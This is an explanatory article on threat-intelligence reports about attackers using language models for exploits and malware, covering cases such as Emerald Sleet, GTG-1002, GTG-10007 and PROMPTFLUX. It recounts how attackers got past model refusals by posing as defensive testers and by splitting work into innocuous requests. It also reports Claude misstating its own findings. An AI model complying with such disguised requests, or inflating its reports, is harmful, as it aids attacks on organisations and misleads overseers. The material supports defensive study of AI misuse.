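# What threat-intelligence reports say about attackers using language models to write exploits

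## How the reports are made, and what Microsoft and OpenAI found in February 2024

In a threat-intelligence report, a security team describes who is attacking computer systems and how. Since February 2024, many of these reports have covered attackers who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text and computer code on request. The best-known reports come from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all run such models. The reports describe "threat actors", the security industry's term for people or groups that plan or carry out attacks, whether for a state or for money.

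There is now little doubt that attackers use models to write phishing emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing. Its conclusions about the development of attack code are weaker. AI appears to have contributed, but other factors probably mattered more, and it is unclear whether models enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of skill. The dispute is about attack code because writing an exploit takes skills that few people have. If a model can supply them, more people can break into systems, and the owners of those systems have less time to install a fix before the attacks start.

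### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that its vendor does not yet know of, or has not yet patched, when attackers use it. Once the flaw is public and (usually) has a patch, it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use against anyone who has not updated. The public CVE catalogue gives known flaws identifiers that include a year, such as CVE-2022-30190.

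Turning a flaw into a dependable attack takes several steps. The attacker has to find a flaw, or read about one that somebody else found, and then work out whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and what input triggers the fault. Code that triggers the fault on a test machine is called a proof of concept, and often it only crashes the program. Getting from a crash to control of the machine is harder, because modern operating systems have protections against it. The exploit then has to work repeatedly on the version and settings the target runs, preferably without setting off alarms, and deliver a payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in.

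For an n-day, much of the early work is already public. "Help with exploits" can therefore mean anything from explaining an old, published flaw to building a reliable attack on an unknown one, and a report of such help is of little use unless the reader knows what the help was. The reader also needs to know the uplift, which is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it.

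### Where the evidence comes from

A company that runs a language model, or model provider, can see how its own accounts use the model. The provider's logs are the best evidence of what an attacker asked for and what the model returned. In June 2026, for example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an analysis of 832 accounts from their work on threat actors. A provider usually loses track of code once the user copies it somewhere else, so it may never learn whether the code worked. It also cannot see what the same person does with a competitor's model. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes actors who appeared to have used both OpenAI's models and those of another American laboratory.

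Investigators also recover files and servers from attacks, or find an exploit before the attacker uses it. This evidence can show that the code works, which account logs seldom do, but it rarely includes a record of how someone wrote it. For example, when Google announced in 2026 that it had identified a zero-day exploit that an attacker had, it wrote "we believe" AI had helped to develop it.

The remaining method is to infer a model's involvement from the style of the code. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists features that the company's analysts take as signs of a model's work: emoji that mark success or failure, chatty comments, long names that restate the obvious, and needless layers of structure. The analysts found the emoji and the comments in malware from a North Korean group, Coral Sleet. But code that ordinary programmers write with the same models has these features too,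 and an attacker can edit them out. Style is also a poor guide to how much the model contributed, because it can look the same whether the model solved the hard part or tidied up a human's solution. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), Microsoft analyst Vlad H pointed out that a small change to the prompt alters how a model writes a program but not what the program does. That weakens the old method of recognising a group by its code, and it must also make AI-written code harder to recognise.

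These reports don't cover attackers who privately run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such use as "entirely offline and outside any oversight". The reports also leave out attackers whom no one has identified, and there is no reason to think that the ones who got caught are typical.

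Counting cases does not give a rate of use, either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents mixes how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If a provider's count of malicious accounts doubles, the cause may be more attackers, more customers of every sort, or a larger team of investigators. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI did not provide even a count, declining to tell the Reuters reporter Satter the volume of activity or the number of suspended accounts (*Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*).

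Uplift is even harder to measure, because it requires a comparison with similar attackers who had no model, and threat reports contain no such group. Measuring it takes an experiment, like the one Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute and reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they set 157 people security challenges, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and gave half of the participants AI tools. The differences in how many people completed a whole attack were mostly too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

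The trial tested people below expert level who used 2025 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half of the participants ran into refusals. Its results cannot be generalized to a state's hacking unit or to later models. Four of the same researchers reached a more alarming conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which compared human participants with AI agents, models that run tools and act on the results. They also warned that capabilities had outgrown the simpler test settings of earlier work.

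The publishers also have products to sell. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use ...*, noted for the Associated Press that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by the time of the first report. In the same article, Gary McGraw, a veteran of computer security, asked why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". On the day of the report, Microsoft also published a magazine issue with an introduction by its chief cybersecurity advisor, Arsenault, in *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*. There Microsoft presented the findings on hackers alongside the result that analysts who used its Security Copilot were 44 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster. Those figures came from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own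 defensive product with 149 people, but nobody had made that kind of comparison for attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) published its November 2025 findings on a page that invites readers to book a product demonstration.

A company that sells AI would like the harm to look small, while one that sells security would like the threat to look large, and several of these companies sell both. This is a reason to give more weight to the actions a report describes than to how it characterizes them, but not a reason to doubt that a group asked a model about a certain flaw.

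### The report of February 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI published paired posts on 14 February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* contains most of the detail, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is shorter. Bob Rotsted, who led OpenAI's work on cybersecurity threats, told Satter that this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers use AI.

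Microsoft started the investigation with attackers it already knew. It was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states, and knew some of the servers and online identities they used. It collected signs of AI use from this infrastructure and passed them to OpenAI, which closed the accounts it could connect with five groups. Microsoft had followed these groups for years, so there are good grounds for attributing the activity to them. However, this method was unlikely to find groups that Microsoft did not know or that signed in from unfamiliar servers. Microsoft called the five groups a sample, chosen to represent the techniques it thought the industry should track.

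Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that other firms call Kimsuky, came closest to using language models for exploitation. It specialised in deceptive emails to experts on North Korea and used the models mostly for that work. It also used them to understand publicly known vulnerabilities, of which Microsoft named one, CVE-2022-30190 ("Follina"), a flaw in the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool. Microsoft had patched Follina in June 2022, and ChatGPT did not appear until that November, so the group was researching an n-day. Neither company reported that the group had asked for or obtained an exploit.

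Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese state-affiliated group, likewise researched "specific technologies, platforms, and vulnerabilities". Microsoft took this to be preliminary information-gathering and did not name the vulnerabilities. The group also used models to write and refine scripts, and asked about the kind of commands an intruder uses after breaking in. Another Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, mostly used the models as a search engine and for help with coding errors. It also asked for code that Microsoft judged potentially malicious, and the model declined. This is the only refusal in the five profiles, which do not describe what the code was meant to do.

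The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects with the Revolutionary Guard, wanted help with code to avoid detection and turn off antivirus software. Attackers need such code after an exploit, on a machine they have already compromised. Microsoft wrote only that the group was "attempting" to get this help. Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence unit also known as Fancy Bear, was the furthest from exploit writing. It read about satellites and radar and asked for help with basic scripting, such as handling files and selecting data.

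Microsoft ended the post with a list of nine categories of AI use, which it offered to the industry as a common vocabulary. The list draws on both the five cases and what Microsoft called "other potential misuse of AI", and four of the nine categories appear in none of the profiles.

| Category in Microsoft's list | Groups whose profile includes it |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
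| Scripting | All five |
| Social engineering | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| Vulnerability research | Emerald Sleet |
| Evasion of anomaly detection | Crimson Sandstorm |
| Development of tools and programs, including malware | None |
| Payload crafting | None |
| Bypass of security features | None |
| Resource development | None |

The categories overlap slightly. For instance, Microsoft mentioned "tooling development" in its text on Charcoal Typhoon but classified the activity as scripting. However, none of the reported cases falls under payload crafting, the category closest to weapon-building.

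Microsoft concluded that its research with OpenAI "has not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". The two companies had also seen no particularly novel techniques. The claim about attacks does not cover other companies' models or models on attackers' own machines. Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice president for customer security, told Satter that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user".

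### How limited was GPT-4?

OpenAI also assessed the model itself, writing that the five groups' activities were consistent with earlier tests by outside experts, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what public tools without AI could already do. That finding came from tests OpenAI had commissioned before it released GPT-4, not from the investigation of the five groups. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes those tests. The experts found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to process at once, and that it "performed poorly at building exploits" for the flaws they had identified.

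The judgement was already about a year old when OpenAI repeated it, and contrary evidence appeared within two months. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on a collection of real, published flaws. The agent exploited 87 percent of them and failed on two. ZAP and Metasploit, two widely used public tools without AI, exploited none. This result bears directly on OpenAI's wording, which used public non-AI tools as the point of comparison. However, the flaws were n-days, and the agent worked from written descriptions of them. A competent human with the same descriptions might have done as well, and the comparison with ZAP and Metasploit does not rule that out.

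Models have improved considerably since then. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested three agent systems on 209 disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory, and the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 201. The agents started with crash diagnostics, and to pass, an attack had to reproduce the visible effects of the flaw. That is closer to a proof of concept than to an exploit that works on a defended target. On five pieces of software whose flaws had no public solution, a different set of systems earned average attack scores between 0.19 and 0.60 out of 1. The researchers stress that they measured what agents do alone, not how much agents improve what people can do.

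OpenAI's 2024 statement was therefore soon out of date as a description of what models can do, but it may well have been right about what the five groups had gained. They had asked for small scripts and explanations of known things, and a search engine could have supplied much of that.

### Microsoft's follow-up of March 2026

Two years later, Microsoft reported in *AI as tradecraft* that threat actors had come to use AI at every stage of an attack, mostly to produce text, code or media. Humans still chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Coral Sleet had used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware, and agentic tools to build fake company websites, set up servers and test its payloads. Microsoft also saw early experiments with agents elsewhere. It saw no large-scale use, and attributed this to the agents' unreliability and the operational risks.

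Almost nothing had changed on exploits. Microsoft now wrote that threat actors use models to research published vulnerabilities and "identify potential exploitation paths", a stronger phrase than anything in its 2024 profile of Emerald Sleet, but the only named example was again Emerald Sleet and CVE-2022-30190. Microsoft added that models make such research more efficient than doing it by hand, but gave no measurement.

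Microsoft's analysts spoke more frankly on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast of 11 March 2026. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo, recalled that the North Korean group Citrine Sleet had recently chained together two browser exploits, and asked whether the country's hackers were using AI for vulnerability research. "I don't know that we've seen that specifically," Greg Schlomer answered. He said the earliest adopters were Coral Sleet and the thousands of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. These remote workers operate in loose cells that are free to try new tools. Citrine Sleet belongs to a more bureaucratic, intelligence-focused part of the system and probably has less freedom to experiment, which would mean that the people best able to judge a model's exploit code were among the slowest to try it.

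Vlad H thought the models were no longer the obstacle, and described how agents might watch for newly published flaws and build an exploit for each one. DeGrippo replied that researchers in the industry were already getting this to work in experiments. Neither attributed it to an actual attacker. When DeGrippo asked whether the past two months looked materially different from two years before, Schlomer said it was still early, but that in six months the answer would be "absolutely".

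## OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on misuse of their own models

After the joint announcement of February 2024, OpenAI kept publishing reports on the accounts it had banned. *Influence and cyber operations: an update*, from October 2024, covered both hacking and political propaganda, and later editions added scams. Few of the cases involve anything close to exploit writing. The closest cases in the October report involved two groups that had asked ChatGPT about vulnerabilities.

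OpenAI reported in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that a suspected Chinese group of that name, which emerged in 2023, used ChatGPT in its hacking operations while sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees and governments. The group asked about individual CVE numbers and how to find servers still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. It also asked for help finding a way into a large car manufacturer's systems. Exploit code for Log4Shell had been online since December 2021, so an experienced group hardly needed a model to write it. The phishing emails carried SugarGh0st, a remote-control program that security researchers had already described. OpenAI did not connect SugarGh0st with ChatGPT or report that the conversations had produced a working exploit.

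CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has attacked industrial control systems, the computers that run water plants and factories. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) reports that the group's accounts researched vulnerabilities, debugged code, and asked for scripting advice and the default passwords of industrial devices. In late 2023 the group had broken into controllers at American water utilities that still had their factory passwords, and an attacker who has the password doesn't need an exploit. OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group no new capability, and it again described no exploit.

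OpenAI concluded that it had seen no evidence of hackers making "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware", as quoted by SC Media. They had used ChatGPT for things they could have done with a search engine or other public tools.

### Malware in pieces

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, described ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin. The most technical case involved a Russian-speaking malware developer who already knew the internals of Windows. *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes how this person used ChatGPT to refine Windows malware, debug code in several languages and set up the servers that would control infected machines. The malware was hidden in a copy of a tool that draws a crosshair on video-game players' screens. Victims installed it themselves, so this attack didn't need an exploit either,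 and OpenAI saw little sign that it had spread.

The malware developer opened accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. The model did help with the code, but no single account contained the whole project.

The June report connected other accounts with two Chinese groups, APT5 and APT15. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) lists vulnerability research, scripting, translation and troubleshooting among the accounts' uses. The users worked on a script for guessing passwords on file servers and looked into automating penetration tests, the authorised break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. This was closer to an attack than Emerald Sleet's reading about Follina, but password guessing doesn't exploit a software flaw, and OpenAI reported no working exploit.

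In October 2025, OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals who had asked its models directly for exploits. The models refused those requests, as well as requests for keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the criminals then sought step-by-step coding help to assemble malware. They got ordinary components, such as code to watch the clipboard or send files through a messaging app. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had given the criminals capabilities "that they could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". It wrote of the report as a whole that attackers were adding AI to existing methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive capability.

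### What a new capability would look like

OpenAI's finding compares a model's help with what is already public, so it can be correct and still miss the uplift to a particular attacker. Textbooks and months-long courses on exploit writing are publicly available. Someone who uses a model to get from the first chapter of a textbook to a working exploit in a weekend has gained a great deal, even though everything the model told them was already in the book.

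The clearest sign of new capability in account logs would be an exploit for an undocumented flaw, with test results showing that it worked. A beginner's gain in ability would be harder to recognise. An investigator might see someone ask elementary questions, paste in error messages they don't understand, and finish with code that seems far beyond their skill. But experts also paste in error messages, and they can look much like novices when they delegate dull work.

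In its October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI put "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website. The ScopeCreep developer spread such requests over many accounts, and OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers can also divide them among several models. A provider could then judge each request correctly and still miss their combined purpose.

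Attackers can build malware from harmless-looking requests. Legitimate programs also read the clipboard, move files and start when the computer does, so an attacker can ask for each function separately and combine them. Exploits are harder to divide up this way, because somebody still has to find the input that turns a fault into control of the machine, and harmless helper scripts won't supply it. But an attacker may not need to hide that step. Defenders ask models for the same thing when they test their own software, so lying about who is asking may be enough.

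The evidence from 2024 and 2025 fits OpenAI's judgement reasonably well. The actors mostly worked on published flaws, passwords and malware, and the models refused some of the direct requests. The RAND trial is also consistent with OpenAI's judgement. Still, that judgement needed reassessing as the models improved.

### OpenAI's reports of 2026

OpenAI's main disruption reports of 2026 have little to do with exploits. The cases OpenAI lists for the February edition involve romance scams, other fraud, the targeting of individuals and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes Chinese accounts that posted about subjects such as data centres and electricity prices. The disruption report dated 30 September on OpenAI's *Security* page is about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. *Disrupting AI-enabled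 "false front" operations*, published on 8 October, covers Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a sham think tank.

In February OpenAI repeated that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools, but the tools it named were websites and social media accounts, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI still stands by its judgement on exploits.

The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since limited GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching, after tests showed that it could develop exploits, including two zero-days. These tests are evidence of the model's abilities, not of attackers using it. But the October 2025 reasoning doesn't automatically apply to this model, because public resources don't contain exploits for unknown flaws.

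### GTG-1002: many attacks, familiar tools

In late 2025, Anthropic was already describing a much larger role for its model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

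The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that seemed routine out of context, and Claude complied.

Anthropic reported that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of the intrusions on its own. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss to its clients, repeats the figure. Anthropic did not explain how it had calculated the share, and a percentage of tasks is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can run hundreds of scans while a human makes the one decision that matters. Anthropic's announcement first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, and the company later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

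Humans chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, allowed Claude to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided what data to take. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

Exploit code played a modest part in the campaign. Claude looked for flaws in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them and tested it. In one sequence Anthropic described, these steps took Claude one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. But the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting those tools to Claude. Anthropic noted that the campaign needed little advanced exploit development, and it reported no zero-days.

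Claude also made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller for exploits than for other tasks, because an agent can run its code and check whether the target responds as it should.

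GTG-1002 is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's view that attackers do old things faster, although "faster" understates the change. A few people directed attacks on about 30 organisations with tools that anyone could download. Before language models, this would have required a larger team, so a group that couldn't assemble one couldn't have run the campaign.

Outside researchers had trouble checking Anthropic's report because it contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include these so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same attacker. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, though he expected existing defences to detect the open-source tools. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and the authorities, which was useful to them but not to outside researchers.

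### New exploits in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, a category that includes far more than exploits.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Published in September, it presents case studies of activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the case studies concern new exploits. The attackers in the hacking cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

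One case is an espionage operation called GTG-10007. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates in computing. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group had some relevant training and experience but wasn't an established hacking unit.

The group built what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its agents translated the internal software of network appliances, such as the devices that guard the edge of a company's network, back into nearly readable code. They looked for possible flaws, wrote exploits for them, and tested the exploits on copies of the product in a lab, revising and retesting any that failed. The work continued while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but they may not all be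 real, since Claude had often exaggerated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

The operators did confirm several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product in their own lab, and they obtained working exploits for several families of appliances. They also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic did not report that any of these attempts succeeded with one of the new exploits. The group broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, but the report also mentions weak passwords, stolen credentials and exposed administration pages as ways in.

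In the other case, a new exploit definitely reached victims. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in how WordPress, the software behind many websites, handles reinstallation. The flaw was a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, and it let the attacker create an administrator account without a valid password. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit and a lab setup for testing it, all in a single session. The exploit worked on at least four websites.

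This goes beyond anything in OpenAI's published cases. Since the flaw was undocumented, the activist could not have downloaded a finished exploit for it. But Anthropic did not say who had found the flaw, and the activist was a capable programmer who had built a custom scanner for stolen AI keys. The case shows that Claude helped write a new exploit that worked in real attacks, but it is unknown whether the activist could have written it alone, perhaps in a few weeks.

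Anthropic could follow the work this far partly because people now use models as agents that run their own tests. The agent sends the results back to the model, so they end up in the provider's records. A new difficulty is that GTG-50029 used API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, that it had stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners.

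Anthropic nevertheless concluded that none of the operations had depended on an "entirely novel technique". An exploit can be new even when its technique is decades old, as when it targets a newly found race condition, which is an old type of flaw. Most zero-days are new examples of known types of flaw. If attackers aren't using new techniques, defenders' general methods still apply, but the owner of a particular website can't assume that a patch exists.

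Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and argues that commentators pay too much attention to exploits relative to other stages of an attack. Its own cases largely support this. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group mostly got in with stolen credentials, and in one intrusion they went from a single developer's token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. That actor also had DarkSword, a chain of iPhone exploits, but Anthropic did not claim that Claude had written it.

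An n-day exploit loses value as people install the patch, so it matters how quickly an attacker can write one. Anthropic lists the race to exploit newly patched flaws among the methods of opportunistic criminals. A group that takes a month to write an exploit may find only neglected systems left to attack, while one that takes a day can reach organisations that update every week, even if the code is identical. OpenAI's distinction between speed and capability therefore doesn't hold for n-day exploits, though it works for an attacker who wants a script tidied up.

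For several cases, the September report lists indicators such as attackers' network addresses and domains, which critics had said were missing from the account of GTG-1002. It lists none for GTG-10007, and it doesn't name the security product or the appliances or give CVE numbers for the flaws. Anthropic may have good reason to leave these details out if the flaws are still unpatched, but without them, Anthropic's own account is the only evidence for the most extensive exploit-writing operation in either company's reports.

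## Google's reports on misuse of Gemini, January 2025 to February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) can examine what attackers type into Gemini, Google's language model. It also tracks hacking groups across Google's other services, which helps it recognise their Gemini accounts. Between January 2025 and February 2026 it published three reports on what it found.

### January 2025: questions about known flaws

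Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed groups used the Gemini web app. Google did the research during 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. With some help from a language model, Google's analysts reviewed prompts from groups they already knew and found users from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups used Gemini most, although China had more groups using it.

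| Country | Hacking groups using Gemini | Reported questions about vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Individual CVEs, exploitation techniques, proof-of-concept code |
| China | More than 20 | Help with taking apart a security product |
| North Korea | 9 | None |
| Russia | 3 | None |

The Iranian groups asked about flaws in internet-connected devices and in WinRM, a Windows service for remote administration. They also researched an open-source tool for breaking into routers. APT42, a group that specialises in phishing, accounted for more than 30 percent of the Iranian groups' use of Gemini. It asked for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and about flaws in products from companies such as MikroTik and Atlassian. Public catalogues contain this information, and Emerald Sleet and CyberAv3ngers had used OpenAI's models for similar research.

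The proof-of-concept code is harder to judge, because GTIG listed it among the Iranian groups' topics without saying whether they wanted Gemini to write new code or explain existing code, or what they got. Security blogs routinely explain published proofs of concept, but writing one for a flaw that has none would be a real step towards an exploit.

Chinese groups mostly wanted help with networks they had already entered, and GTIG compared their prompts to those of an IT administrator. One group tried and failed to get help reverse engineering Carbon Black, a product that monitors computers for intruders. North Korean groups used Gemini to draft cover letters for undercover IT jobs and asked for code to record from webcams. A Russian group asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language. GTIG suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western services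 or running models on their own machines, where a provider would not log their prompts.

Gemini refused requests for ransomware and for a tool to flood websites with traffic, even when the users pasted in published prompts meant to defeat its restrictions. Attempts to get help abusing Google's own products also failed. But none of the failed requests GTIG described was for an exploit, so they don't show whether Gemini would have written one.

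GTIG concluded that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It had not observed them using AI to discover new vulnerabilities either (Fortune, 2025).

### The comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

GTIG wrote that generative AI gives skilled attackers a useful framework, much as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike do. Metasploit includes a large collection of ready-made exploits for published flaws, which the user can launch at a chosen target. Cobalt Strike is commercial software for controlling machines after a break-in. Both are used in authorised security tests, and attackers have used both for years. An expert can work without them but saves time by not building everything from scratch.

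GTIG described AI as a learning and productivity tool that helps less skilled attackers build tools and adopt existing techniques sooner. It thought the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give anyone breakthrough capabilities.

The comparison with Metasploit still gives reason for concern, because Metasploit lets people launch exploits they could never have written. A model that did the same for a novice would provide a lot of uplift, even if the attack was old. Metasploit also contains only exploits that somebody has already written, a limit that doesn't apply to a model that can write its own. The comparison therefore works only while models mostly repackage existing material, which seems a fair description of what GTIG saw in 2024.

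GTIG repeated the comparison in November 2025 but made a stronger claim about less skilled attackers. It said AI now gave them "the opportunity to develop sophisticated tooling", whatever their technical ability. GTIG did not give an example of an unskilled attacker who had used Gemini to write a working exploit.

### November 2025: malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. It said attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at GTIG, wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" it.

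The announcement was about malware that contacts a language model while it runs. One example, PROMPTFLUX, is a dropper, a program that installs other malware. It was designed to request new versions of its own code from Gemini so that antivirus software looking for the old code would miss it. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for programs that contacted Gemini. PROMPTFLUX's author had disabled the self-updating function in the samples GTIG examined, and GTIG judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's network or device.

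APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator while it requested Windows commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. It then ran those commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. GTIG said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

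Neither program used a model to write an exploit. PROMPTSTEAL queried a model after somebody had run it on the machine, and it requested ordinary commands that a Windows administrator would know. Malware could in principle request an exploit from a model while running, but GTIG described no such case.

The two uses of AI also leave different evidence. PROMPTFLUX contained the prompts it would send to Gemini and an API key, so anyone who obtained the file could see that it used a model. An exploit written with a model need not contain either. Malware that calls a model is therefore easier to find and document, and its prominence in Google's report doesn't mean it was more common or more useful to attackers than AI help with exploits.

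GTIG listed five malware families, but only three had appeared in operations. One of these, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools and did not use a model to attack anyone. The other two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, were experimental. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* identifies PROMPTLOCK as the university's own proof of concept, which the security company ESET had initially mistaken for an active threat.

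### How weak was the malware?

Outside researchers thought the announcement exaggerated the malware's importance. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, as saying that PROMPTFLUX assumed Gemini "just instinctively knows how to evade antiviruses (it doesn't)". The malware also had nothing to ensure that a rewritten version would differ from the old one or work. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, reports a broader objection Hutchins made that year: malware that rewrites itself is decades old, and security products have long since responded by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like.

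*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) quotes the security consultant Tony Gee calling the discoveries "pretty minor". David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro pointed out that such malware stops working if it loses access to the model, as happened when Google disabled the keys. Its traffic can also reveal it on a network where nothing else uses Gemini.

GTIG had made some of these points itself. It described PROMPTFLUX as experimental and reported that the self-updating function was switched off. John Hultquist, its chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the activity was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, told Axios that this was not "the sky is falling". GTIG and its critics therefore mostly agreed about what PROMPTFLUX could do but disagreed about whether it counted as part of a "new phase".

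The critics have the better case on PROMPTFLUX. PROMPTSTEAL is harder to dismiss because a military intelligence unit used it in real attacks. But the unit could surely have written the same commands without a model, so the attacks show that it adopted AI but are little evidence that AI made it more capable.

### Exploit work in the November report

According to the November report, Gemini at first declined to give exploitation advice to a China-linked actor, but gave it after the actor lied about why it wanted the information. In a diagram of the actor's activity, Google Threat Intelligence Group also listed improvements to public proof-of-concept scripts and the mass exploitation of email servers through n-day flaws. The actor also worked on a program to find vulnerable email servers on government domains.

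Improving a proof of concept is part of exploit development, so this case went further than the Iranian questions of 2024. However, GTIG did not report how much Gemini improved the scripts or whether they worked against a victim. The actor's questions about credentials suggested that it had access to several compromised organisations, but GTIG did not link that access to the exploits.

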